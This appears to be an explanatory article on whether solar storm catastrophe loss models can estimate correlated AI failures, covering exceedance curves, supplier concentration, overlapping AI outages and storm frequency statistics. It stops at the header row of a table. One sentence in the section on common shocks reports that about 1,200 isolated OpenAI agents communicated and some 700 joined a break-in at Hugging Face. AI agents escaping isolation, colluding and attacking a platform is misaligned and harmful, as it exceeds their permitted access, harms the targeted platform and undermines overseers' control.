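# Solar storm loss models and the estimation of correlated AI failures

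## What a catastrophe model does and why solar storms are compared with AI failures

A catastrophe model is a computer model that estimates the losses from rare, destructive events. It links a hazard, such as a hurricane, to the things in its path, the damage they would suffer and the cost of that damage. The first models appeared in the 1980s and covered extreme weather. *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), a guide from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, lists terrorism and cyberattacks among the later additions. Solar storms are another candidate, because a severe one could disrupt power, satellites and navigation on several continents within a day. Some insurers and researchers now have a similar worry about artificial intelligence, because many businesses rely on a small number of AI models and a flaw in one could make all of its users fail together. Whether the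 method used for storms can estimate the losses from such a failure depends on how it works and on its assumptions.

### From an eruption on the Sun to a failing transformer

The largest storms start with a magnetic eruption near a group of sunspots, and the effects reach Earth in stages. X-rays from the flare arrive first. According to the National Weather Service, they stop the ionosphere (the upper layer of the atmosphere that can conduct electricity) from reflecting long-range radio waves. Fast protons can follow within half an hour to several hours, damaging satellites and exposing people on high-altitude polar flights to radiation. The coronal mass ejection, a cloud of about a billion tons of charged gas that carries its own magnetic field, arrives last. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Geomagnetic Storms* gives the cloud's usual travel time as several days, but some of the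 most intense storms arrive in as little as 18 hours.

The harm the cloud does depends on the direction of its magnetic field. If that field points south, opposite to Earth's, energy passes efficiently into the region of space around the planet, electric currents there grow, and the magnetic field at ground level fluctuates. This disturbance is called a geomagnetic storm, and forecasters measure it with the Kp index, a planetary average of magnetic disturbance, and grade it from G1 to G5.

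A fluctuating magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground, which drives a geomagnetically induced current (GIC) through long conductors such as power lines. The current alternates so slowly, at a tenth of a cycle per second or less, that it acts almost like direct current on a transformer built for 50 or 60 cycles per second. The transformer's iron core then saturates during half of every cycle. LaNeve, Oughton and colleagues (2025), in *Brace for Impact*, trace three kinds of failure to this saturation. The windings can overheat until they are permanently damaged. The transformer can draw so much reactive power, the part of the supply that sustains voltage without doing work, that the grid's voltage collapses. Distortions in the current can also trip protective equipment that takes undamaged transformers out of service, which is roughly how Quebec's grid failed in 1989.

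The storm also heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases drag on satellites in low orbit, while uneven patches in the ionosphere bend radio signals and cause GPS errors. The G5 storm of May 2024 caused no catastrophic damage, but NASA (2025) recorded tripped high-voltage lines, overheated transformers, extra drag on thousands of satellites, and trans-Atlantic flights on more southerly routes. GPS-guided tractors also veered off course during planting, which cost the average affected farm about $17,000.

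Such a storm causes failures in two ways. The magnetic disturbance is a common shock, a single event that acts on many units at the same time, so their failures are not independent. There is also contagion, the spread of failure from one unit to another, as when a voltage collapse starts at a few substations and pulls down their neighbors. A loss estimate has to account for both, and each requires different mathematics.

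### Why past claims cannot set the price

A car insurer can price next year's policies from last year's claims because thousands of separate accidents average out. Large storms are too rare for this to work. If a storm of a certain size has a 1-in-200 chance of striking in any year, there is a 78 percent chance that the last fifty years of claims include no such storm, and an insurer using only those claims would set the price at zero. If the claims include one such storm, the insurer would estimate its chance at 1 in 50 per year and charge four times too much.

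Older records do not help much either, because the things at risk have changed. The largest solar storm on record, in 1859, burned telegraph equipment, but there were no power grids or satellites for it to damage. Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025), in *Catastrophe Risk*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, therefore reject historical claims as a basis for projecting most kinds of catastrophe loss. The industry came to this view after Hurricane Andrew, which caused about 20 billion dollars of insured losses in 1992 and drove eleven US insurers into insolvency. The surviving insurers then began to rely on catastrophe models.

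### The four parts of the model

Without past insurance claims to work from, a modeler estimates losses by starting from their cause. The model has four parts (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and loss), though the names vary between handbooks. Rico and Cheeppensuk note in *Insuring Solar Storms* that no industry-standard model exists for solar storms, and they propose the usual four parts as a starting point. Oughton, Bor and other academic researchers (2024) went further and built all four parts for the US power grid in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*. Their model provides an example of each part.

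The hazard part describes the possible events, including how strong each would be at every location and how often it would occur. Oughton and colleagues took magnetic measurements from past storms, calculated the electric fields those storms produced in the ground, and fitted a statistical distribution to the peaks. They used this distribution to estimate the field at each site in storms that recur on average every 100, 150, 200 or 250 years.

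Exposure means the people, assets and activities that an event could affect. For a hurricane, it is a list of buildings with their locations, construction and value. For the solar storm, it is a map of 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines, which the researchers used to calculate the current that would reach each transformer.

The vulnerability part of the model converts the strength of the event into damage, usually with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a unit fails at each intensity. In the grid model, the curve depends on a transformer's age and configuration. Nobody knows the exact configuration of every transformer in the country, so the researchers drew the unknown details at random many times and recorded which substations failed in each run.

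The last part converts failures into money. An insurer's version applies deductibles and policy limits. A government cares about the whole economy, so Oughton and colleagues assigned households and firms to nearby substations and added up the output lost where the power failed. They then applied an input-output model, which uses the trade between industries to trace how a loss in one reduces output in others. They estimated that a 250-year storm would cost about 2 billion dollars for each day of outage. The estimate covers only transformer overheating and omits voltage collapse and cascading failure, so it captures the common shock but not contagion within the grid.

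### What comes out, and how to read it

A finished model simulates tens or hundreds of thousands of events, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025). It produces a distribution of losses, not a forecast of any particular event. If the simulation covers 10,000 years, the modeler can rank the years by their losses, and the fiftieth largest is the loss that a year exceeds with a probability of 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent. The chance that losses in a year exceed a given amount is called the exceedance probability. Plotting it for every amount gives the exceedance curve, the model's main output. Clark and colleagues suggest thinking of the curve as a fuzzy area because the data behind its far end are so thin.

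The return period expresses the same information in years. It is the average time between events of at least a given size, so a 0.5 percent annual chance corresponds to a return period of 200 years. A 200-year event can happen in two successive years, and the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 14 percent, so the term misleads people who take it to mean that events come at regular intervals. US insurers commonly look at the 100-year and 250-year losses, and European insurers at the 200-year loss.

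Expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability. An event that costs 10 billion dollars and has a return period of 200 years has an expected cost of 10 billion times 0.005, or 50 million dollars a year. An insurer that collected this amount each year, with no expenses and no investment income, would need two centuries to save enough for the event. If the event came in the third year, the fund would hold 150 million dollars against a bill of 10 billion. The expected loss is therefore a sensible basis for a premium, but it is of very little use for judging whether anyone could pay for the event. An insurer needs the far end of the exceedance curve to judge that, and enough capital to cover the losses shown there.

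The far end of the curve also depends on how losses are related. If the insurer adds a second portfolio just like the first, with its own 1-in-200 chance of a 10-billion-dollar loss each year, the expected cost doubles to 100 million dollars a year whether or not the losses are related. Independent disasters would strike both portfolios in the same year about once in 40,000 years, but if one event causes both, the insurer loses 20 billion dollars once every 200 years on average. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open catastrophe-modeling platform, explains that modelers can therefore add up average annual losses from separate models but have to recalculate the exceedance curve for the combined business.

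Insurers use the term accumulation for the build-up of losses that one event could trigger at once. A company can usually limit its hurricane accumulation by selling policies in other regions, but this helps less with solar storms, because a large one could cover far more ground than a hurricane does. A solar storm could also cause losses across types of insurance that seem separate. Lloyd's, in *Shining a light on solar storms*, lists property, business interruption, energy, aviation and marine cargo policies that a single storm could affect.

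### How businesses come to share an AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the basis of many products. Training the most advanced ones is expensive, so few companies do it. The developer sells access to the model, software firms build products on it, and other businesses buy those products. A hospital's note-taking software and a bank's complaints software may come from unrelated vendors but send their text to the same model, and the hospital and the bank may not know this.

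Many businesses are already at the end of these chains. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in some business function around the start of 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because large firms use it more. Not all of that use is critical, and the figures do not distinguish a firm that drafts emails with AI from one that could not operate without it.

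Evidence is mixed on whether all this use depends on only a few suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranked companies by their position in the network of supply relationships and found Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic at its center. But its data collection started from the large model providers, which would tend to place them there. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, suggests that the supply of models is less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many different models, a dozen suppliers shared the traffic. The largest had 19 percent, so a single fault could still put about a fifth of the traffic at risk. This figure may understate concentration, because customers who choose such a platform probably spread their use more than most. Cloud computing, on which the models run, is more concentrated, with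 three firms holding 63 percent of the market.

Concentration risk is the risk that many users fail at the same time because they depend on the same supplier or component. Correlation risk is the risk that separate AI systems make similar errors even though no shared supplier has failed, perhaps because their developers trained them on much the same data. Buying from several vendors reduces concentration risk only if those vendors do not themselves depend on the same supplier or component. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which considers insurers that use AI for their own risk calculations, points out that several vendors built on one foundation model pass on the same error.

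AI failures resemble solar storms in that one cause affects many industries at once, there are almost no past claims to study, and insurers gain little protection by spreading policies across regions. An AI model has users everywhere its developer sells it, so who a failure affects depends on software dependencies rather than geography.

### Six premises

Resemblance is a reason to try the method, and no more than that. For a storm-style estimate of AI losses to work, six things have to be true:

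1. Analysts can trace the failures to one definable event.
2. They can estimate how often such an event happens.
3. They can map the exposed units and each unit's chance of failing.
4. They can measure the dependence between failures, in extreme conditions as well as ordinary ones.
5. They can model how losses spread and how long they last.
6. The result is reliable enough for its intended use.

The premise about dependence is the easiest to overlook, because the expected loss comes out the same without it. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly frequency of an event, $p_i$ the chance that unit $i$ fails when the event occurs, and $v_i$ the direct cost if it does. The expected annual direct loss is

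$$\lambda \sum_i p_i v_i$$

and no term in it describes whether the units fail together. The exceedance curve, by contrast, changes completely, as the two portfolios above showed. Nor will an average correlation do. Two AI systems might make unrelated mistakes on everyday questions and still break on the same rare input. Statisticians call this tail dependence, the tendency of units to fail together in extreme conditions, and data from ordinary days can miss it entirely.

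Which premises matter depends on what the method is used for. An insurer needs to know how often an AI model is likely to fail in order to set a premium, but a regulator can work out which hospitals would lose a service if that model went down without knowing the frequency. The method could therefore be too unreliable for pricing but still useful for planning.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the whole chain of a solar storm loss model to AI, though existing work uses parts of it. The study behind PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares solar flares and misaligned AI as threats to humanity and ranks AI as the greater one, but it does not transfer a loss model. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* addresses financing and proposes adapting catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a return for bearing the losses from a named disaster.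 Investors would still want an estimate of those losses before pricing the bonds.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) comes closer because it uses the statistical tools that insurers and banks apply to correlated and extreme losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which deals with software companies that sell AI services under a usage cap, also comes closer. It recommends copulas, functions that join separate loss distributions into a joint one without changing them, and describes the actuarial methods as mature. But there is no loss history for AI catastrophes from which to estimate tail dependence, so the paper uses cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases as stand-ins. It is still unknown whether these behave like a failure of a widely used AI model, and finding out requires data rather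 than the mathematics of copulas.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes accumulation risk from AI as low or manageable for now because most deployments are narrow, but predicts that this will change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. It also says that traditional actuarial methods help least with accumulation risk.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty with the hazard itself. A solar storm comes from outside the grid, and forecasters can grade it by Kp before anyone has counted the damage. A foundation model might fail because an update made it worse at one class of requests, someone disclosed a security hole in the software that serves it, or a regulator pulled it from the market. Any of these would affect every business using the model at the same time, with "no exogenous trigger and no obvious severity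 scale." A fragility curve needs such a scale for its horizontal axis.

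## When many failures count as one event

A catastrophe model counts events, so its builders must decide where one event ends and the next begins. This is fairly easy for solar storms, because magnetometers record when the disturbance starts and when the field settles again, usually within a few days. The storm's footprint follows from physics, because the electric field in the ground is stronger at high magnetic latitudes and over rock that conducts poorly. Forecasters see the eruption leave the Sun and often have most of a day to warn grid operators. They learn the direction of the magnetic field in the erupted cloud only when the cloud passes spacecraft between the Sun and Earth, usually less than an hour before it arrives.

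Counting solar storms requires a rule, because one group of sunspots can launch several clouds within days. Property insurers have the same problem with windstorms and floods. Their reinsurance contracts often include an hours clause, which treats all losses from one cause within a fixed window (commonly 72 hours for wind) as a single event. Applying the clause depends on agreement about the cause. When several AI services fail on the same morning, it may be unclear whether they had a common cause.

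### Common shock, contagion and coincidence

Suppose two AI services, A and B, fail on the same day. If a common shock caused both failures, B would have failed even if A had kept working. If A's failure spread to B by contagion, B would have survived had A kept working. If it was a coincidence, the two failed for unrelated reasons.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea of financial contagion to studies of the 1930s bank runs, when local failures spread through the banking system. They quote the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who defined systemic risk by an event that "ignites a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions." For AI, they separate single-model risk, where many organizations adopt the same model, from multi-model risk, where several models fail in "synchronized, or connected, ways." The multi-model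 category is too broad for a loss model because synchronized failures can come from a common shock and connected ones from contagion, and the two need different calculations.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, draw the line more sharply. They study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, working together inside one organization. In what they call a cascading reliability failure, one agent's error passes to others and grows. In a monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models break on the same input without any message passing between them. Contagion among agents has already occurred outside the literature: in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,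 according to the evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

A tally of joint failures cannot separate a common shock from contagion. Let each service fail for its own reasons on a fraction $a$ of days. If a shared fault also takes down both on a fraction $c$ of days, the chance that both are down on a given day is

$$c + (1-c)\,a^2$$

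If there is no shared fault, but either service's failure has a chance $t$ of overloading the other, it is

$$a^2 + 2a(1-a)\,t$$

If $a$ is 1 percent, coincidence alone would put both services out on 1 day in 10,000. Either a shared fault on 0.2 percent of days or a 10 percent chance of overload would raise this to about 21 days in 10,000. The outage records would look nearly identical in the two cases, but spare capacity at B would prevent most of the contagion and none of the damage from a shared fault. Analysts therefore need evidence about causes, mostly from the companies' own incident reports.

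### Four kinds of AI shock

The AI failures that could affect many users at once fall into four kinds. The table compares them on the features that make a solar storm easy to define.

| Kind of shock | Start | Footprint | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at a shared provider | Clear, often to the minute | The provider's customers, and their customers | Usually none |
| Faulty update or hidden flaw in a shared model | Clear for an update, unclear for a hidden flaw | Products that use the affected version | None, unless the developer releases the update in stages |
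| Attack on a vulnerability in a shared component | Disputable: discovery, disclosure or first attack | Unpatched systems that attackers can reach and choose to attack | Hours or days, if disclosure comes before the attacks |
| Similar errors in separately built systems | Often none | Unknown until complaints accumulate | None |

An outage at a shared provider comes closest to a storm. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes one at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. A timing error in an automated system left a database service in one region without a working internet address. The fault spread to the services that start new servers, balance traffic and check identities. Backlogs kept some of them down after the database had recovered, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. ChatGPT, Snapchat, Slack and Atlassian all had trouble. The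 outage was a common shock to those companies but contagion among Amazon's own services, so the label depends on which units the analyst is counting. A blackout is likewise contagion among substations and a common shock to the shops they supply.

A cloud failure can spread in a much less obvious pattern than a solar storm's damage. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a policy update with blank fields to its systems worldwide within seconds, and many Google services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, then lost several of its own services for almost two and a half hours, because one of them relied on outside storage that failed in the Google outage. Customers who had bought from both companies to be safe had a single point of failure without knowing it. A solar storm weakens toward the equator, but a faulty file does as much harm in Singapore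 as in Virginia if both receive it.

A faulty update to a shared model also has a definite start, because the developer knows when it went out, and the developer can often reverse it. A hidden flaw has no such clear start, because it is present from release but does no harm until someone sends the kind of input that exposes it. The service stays up, so the failure does not appear on any status page. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with systematically biased outputs, which would carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation. In principle, the footprint is every product on the affected version, but customers of those products may not know which version they use.

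Even when the causes of failures are known, the count can depend on what is treated as one event. OpenAI (2026) traced two outages on July 25, 2026, lasting 51 and 34 minutes, to the same incompatible configuration update, although service had recovered for an hour and a half between them. OpenAI (2026) also reported that failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider had disrupted one region two days earlier. After the initial recovery, the provider's automatic defenses against traffic floods caused a second wave of disruption. Those two days included four periods of downtime but only two original causes. Counting original causes is better for a loss model, because otherwise one bad update would enter the frequency estimate twice.

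The catalogue also needs a minimum event size. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classes a short loss of service as a limited AI incident, although the outage led to no reported injury or other serious harm. That may suit a public register, but in a catastrophe model that weighted every entry equally, hundreds of trivial events would obscure the rare large ones. Storm modelers can set their threshold by magnetic intensity. For outages, the nearest equivalents are the number of services affected and the hours lost, but both describe the consequences of the failure more than its cause.

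### Three services down on one morning

*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compares the companies' incident records and reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all impaired for the same 93 minutes on September 3, 2026. Anthropic began investigating errors in Claude at 9:26 a.m. Eastern time, SpaceXAI's Grok failed at about 9:30, and OpenAI opened its incident at 10:43. Claude recovered at 12:16 p.m., ChatGPT at 12:55 and Grok at 1:07. Outside monitors also detected half an hour of failures at Google's Gemini, which Google did not list as an incident.

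There is a good case that Claude and Grok suffered a common shock. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data center and apologized to its "compute partners," which include Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that data center's capacity. The two companies also share a larger Memphis site, Colossus 2, with the coding company Cursor. But Anthropic attributed its outage only to infrastructure problems, and it also relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that it was unclear which partners the Memphis failure affected. Still, two failures within minutes of each other, at companies that share data centers, are unlikely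 to be a coincidence.

The ChatGPT outage is harder to classify. It began more than an hour later, which would fit contagion, because people and programs that could not reach Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek explains that this could happen even if nobody chose to switch. Many businesses use gateway software that automatically redirects requests when one provider fails, and programs that get no answer often keep retrying, so traffic can surge at a shared backup service. But OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error. Unless extra traffic triggered that error, the outage was a coincidence.

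Coincidences are more common than they may seem. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) lists about 88.8 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 44.8 at OpenAI during that month. January has 744 hours, so if the incidents had struck independently and at random times, the two companies would have had problems simultaneously for about

$$\frac{88.8 \times 44.8}{744} \approx 5.3 \text{ hours}$$

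Most of those incidents were minor, however, and three broad outages would rarely coincide by chance. If three providers each had five three-hour outages a month at random times, all three would be down together about once in 14 years. But real outages do not come at random times. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) describes Claude's disruptions as clustering around surges in demand and new model releases. If rival services are busiest at the same hours, they will fail together more often than they would by chance, even if they share no equipment and no traffic moves between them.

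September 3 is therefore best read as two events, one in Memphis and one at OpenAI, with contagion between them possible but unproven. An analyst might catalogue the morning as one large event or as two or three smaller ones, with the same total loss. A business that had planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT lost both for an hour and a half whatever the cause. The hours of overlap are therefore enough to work out what that morning cost, but estimating how often such a morning will recur requires knowing the cause.

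### When the storm itself stops the AI

A solar storm could also make AI systems fail by cutting power to the data centers that run them. This case has a clear start and a physical cause, and the storm model already supplies part of the footprint. The rest depends on how each site gets its electricity. The owner of Colossus 2, which has 946 megawatts of computing equipment according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), installed natural gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi to power the site quickly. In a grid failure, a data center with its own turbines might keep running if gas kept flowing and the network links stayed up, while one that depends on the grid would run only until its backup power ran out.

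A single solar storm can cause AI losses far outside the area it blacks out, which makes its total loss hard to add up. A hospital inside the blackout may lose its AI service as well as grid power, but the power outage alone would have caused most of its loss. A hospital a thousand miles away keeps its power and loses only the AI, because the data center that serves it is inside the blackout. Adding a full AI loss to the storm loss for every customer would count much of the first hospital's loss twice, while modeling only the blackout area would leave out the second hospital.

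### Flaws that attackers may never use

A vulnerability in widely used software exposes many systems to the same danger, but none of them fails until someone attacks it. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, December 2026). Five days after the fixes, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

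The PHP flaws were common to a huge number of websites, but the losses from attacks were apparently small, so whether this was a catastrophe-sized event depends on whether one counts websites or losses. Similarly, a large cloud from the Sun can reach Earth and do little harm if its magnetic field points north. But grid operators have no influence over the direction of that field, while the PHP flaws did little damage at least partly because people installed fixes and closed sites. The closures caused losses of their own. Records of only successful attacks would omit both these precautionary losses and the near miss.

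Other vulnerabilities show that such an event can be hard to date. The security firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed a flaw in WordPress, the website software, on July 17, 2026. According to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026), working attack code appeared within hours and scanning for vulnerable sites followed at once. The disclosure date is therefore a reasonable start for that event. In *Field Notes*, MacDonald found that a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, was quietly probed for 17 days before the vendor disclosed anything. Dating that event from its disclosure would leave out the probing.

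None of this software is AI, but AI products also run on shared software, and a flaw there would raise the same questions. The set of vulnerable systems would shrink as users installed the fix, and attackers would choose their targets from those that remained. They might attack the most valuable targets first or wait for a holiday weekend. A solar storm involves no such choices, so a modeler cannot simply replace the map of its footprint with a list of vulnerable systems.

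### Similar errors without an outage

The most direct study of failures with no obvious trigger is *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on November 23, 2026. Researchers at the university interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September. The interviewees' expertise covered insurance, technology, cybersecurity, law and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

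The report divides the danger into concentration risk and correlation risk. Its example of a shared dependency is the 2024 global IT outage, in which a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices, though AI was not involved. Correlation risk is harder to see because every system appears to be working. Contagion has no category of its own, though Zurich's earlier article, *How to navigate a safe AI transformation*, mentions cascading failures alongside concentration.

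The researchers and Zurich also sorted AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, summarizes them:

1. Limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover.
2. Losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once.
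3. Errors that are hard to understand, where liability or the path to the decision is unclear.
4. Systemic losses whose causes and scale nobody can readily determine in advance.

A storm-style model suits the zone where causes are identifiable and effects are wide, because without an identifiable cause the modeler has no event to simulate. Zurich expects risks to move between zones as adoption, controls and the ability to recover change, so better records of which products use which AI model could make it possible to simulate some failures that can't be simulated now.

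The report lacks the numbers such a model would need. As Business Quarter points out, it does not measure how often systemic AI failures occur or what they cost. Its zones are conceptual, with no failure probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees work for the insurer that co-wrote the report. Interviews like these are good evidence of what an insurer worries about and how its managers think losses could spread, but they cannot establish that separate AI systems fail alike, which requires measuring the systems' errors.

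Zurich's practical advice does not depend on such numbers. It recommends that companies map the AI they depend on beyond their direct suppliers, decide who is accountable for it and limit what the systems may do. Companies should also test whether they could override AI decisions, switch to an alternative or keep critical work going without AI. For very large losses, the report raises the possibility of public-private schemes like those for natural catastrophes and terrorism. Rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions could be early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable.

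### Errors found months later

Correlated errors may come to light only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies, according to Netzwoche. By then the wrong decisions may be months or years old, and the modeler has to choose which year to assign the losses to. Suppose several lenders use separately built AI systems that all wrongly reject the same kind of applicant. This goes on for three years until a court case exposes it, and each year's rejections eventually cost the lenders a total of $4 million in compensation. Dating the losses by decision gives three years with losses of $4 million each, while dating them by discovery gives one year with a loss of $12 million and two with none. The average annual loss is the same, but only dating by discovery produces a year with losses above $10 million.

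Liability insurers already face this problem and settle it in the contract. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim arrives much later. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, usually as long as the harm happened after an agreed cutoff date. An AI loss model could use either convention, as long as it used the same one for both frequency and losses.

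Choosing a date does not turn the errors into one event. If all the lenders had used the same faulty model, it would be reasonable to count one long event, from the release of the fault to its correction. The premise that analysts can trace the failures to one definable event would then hold, although, unlike a solar storm, the event would come without warning. If the systems were built separately, there may be no single release to count from. Their developers may have used similar data at different times, and each system may have begun making the error in a different month. Modeling these as many failures with an increased chance of occurring together is more accurate than inventing a single shock behind them.

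A shock may still come later, when the error becomes public. A court ruling against one lender could prompt claims against all the others within weeks. Unlike the errors, the ruling has a date, a footprint set by the court's jurisdiction and plenty of warning, because the case may have been running for years. An insurer could reasonably treat the ruling as the event. The model would then need the frequency of such rulings, which depends on courts and claimants as well as on how often AI systems make the same mistake.

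## Estimating how often a rare event happens

Once analysts have agreed on what counts as one event, they need to estimate how often it happens. For solar storms, they choose a measure of storm size, fit a distribution to the peaks of past storms, and extrapolate the fitted curve to sizes that instruments have seldom or never recorded. Published estimates of how often a storm like that of 1859 occurs differ by a factor of more than thirty, even though most of them come from the same record.

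### Choosing a measure and a tail

The Kp index that forecasters use stops at 9, so it cannot distinguish a very large storm from an extreme one. Statisticians usually prefer the disturbance storm-time index (Dst). A storm weakens the horizontal part of Earth's magnetic field at low latitudes, and Dst is the hourly average of that weakening at four observatories, in nanoteslas (nT). The values are negative, but this section drops the minus sign. On a quiet day Dst stays within about 20 nT of zero. The 1989 storm that blacked out Quebec reached 589 nT, the highest value since the index began in 1957.

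Dst has a long record, but it is a poor guide to damage. Open Philanthropy's *The risk of geomagnetic storms* points out that power grids are most vulnerable to magnetic swings that last seconds or minutes, and that most of the grids at risk are at higher latitudes than the Dst observatories. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, chose a measure more closely related to damage. Its *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) uses the electric field in the ground, calculated from 21 years of magnetic readings in northern Europe. Four statistical fits put the 100-year field between 3.4 and 4.0 volts per kilometer, but the upper ends of their 95 percent intervals ranged from 5.6 to 12.3. NERC set its benchmark at 8 volts per kilometer.

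How rare a storm is can depend on which feature is measured. *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* (Elvidge and Themens, 2024) found that the storm's peak was a 1-in-12.5-year event and its duration a 1-in-41-year event.

The next step is to divide the hourly record into storms. Open Philanthropy treated consecutive hours above 100 nT as one storm and merged episodes less than 48 hours apart. Without a rule like this, the sample looks larger than it is. An earlier analysis treated 121 hourly readings above 280 nT as separate observations, although they came from 26 storms.

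Then comes the choice of distribution, which matters most in the tail, where the largest storms are. Under a power law, the chance that a storm reaches at least size $x$ is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest size the law covers and $\alpha$ sets how fast the chance falls. Each doubling of size divides the frequency by the same number. Under a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of storm size follows a bell curve, each further doubling in the tail divides the frequency by a larger number than the one before. The two can look much alike where there are plenty of data. In an illustration by Open Philanthropy, a power law gives a 10 percent chance of an outcome above 10, and a lognormal curve gives 1 percent.

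Extreme value theory offers a way to avoid choosing between them. For nearly any distribution, the part above a high threshold $u$ comes close to one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail like a power law's, and a negative $\xi$ means that storms have a maximum possible size. Open Philanthropy fitted this curve to storms above 150 nT in the Dst record. It estimated a 0.33 percent chance per decade of a storm of at least 850 nT, a common estimate for the 1859 storm, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 4.0 percent. A power law fitted to the same record gave 17.6 percent. The largest recorded storms fall below the power-law line, which favors the lower figure.

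The lower figure depends heavily on which version of the Dst index is used. When Open Philanthropy used a version from which the US Geological Survey had removed regular daily and seasonal cycles, the estimate fell from 0.33 to 0.001 percent, while the upper end of the interval hardly moved, from 4.0 to 4.1 percent. The upper end is therefore more dependable. Open Philanthropy also recommends that planners emphasize it, because the record begins almost a century after 1859 and solar activity may have been unusually mild since.

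There is also no good evidence for a largest possible storm. *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (Love, 2019) found the Dst data insufficient to locate an upper limit. A July 2026 study in *Nature*, reported in Space.com's *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?*, concluded that an apparent ceiling on Earth's response to the strongest solar wind may result from measuring the wind too far from Earth.

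### How often a storm like that of 1859 returns

Some researchers give a chance per decade and others a return period. If storms strike independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in $t$ years for a storm with return period $R$ is

$$p = 1 - e^{-t/R}$$

A return period of about 78 years corresponds to a 12 percent chance per decade, and one of 150 years to about 6.5 percent.

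The 12 percent figure, which newspapers quoted widely, comes from *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Riley, 2012). Riley fitted a power law and assumed that the Sun's behavior does not change over time. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015) found that a lognormal distribution fits the storms of 1957 to 2012 better than a power law. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) fitted both distributions.

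Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, dropped the assumption of a constant rate because it failed a statistical test. Large storms tend to cluster, so the paper uses a distribution of waiting times in which the chance of another storm falls as time passes since the last one. A team led by Sandra Chapman of the University of Warwick used a longer record in *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles*. The aa index is older and coarser than Dst, but it covers 14 solar cycles rather than five. EarthSky quotes the team's estimate of a 0.7 percent chance per year. Love (2012), in *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events*, counted one such storm in the 153 years since 1859 and did not fit a curve to storm sizes.

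| Estimate | Method | Chance per decade | 95% interval | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
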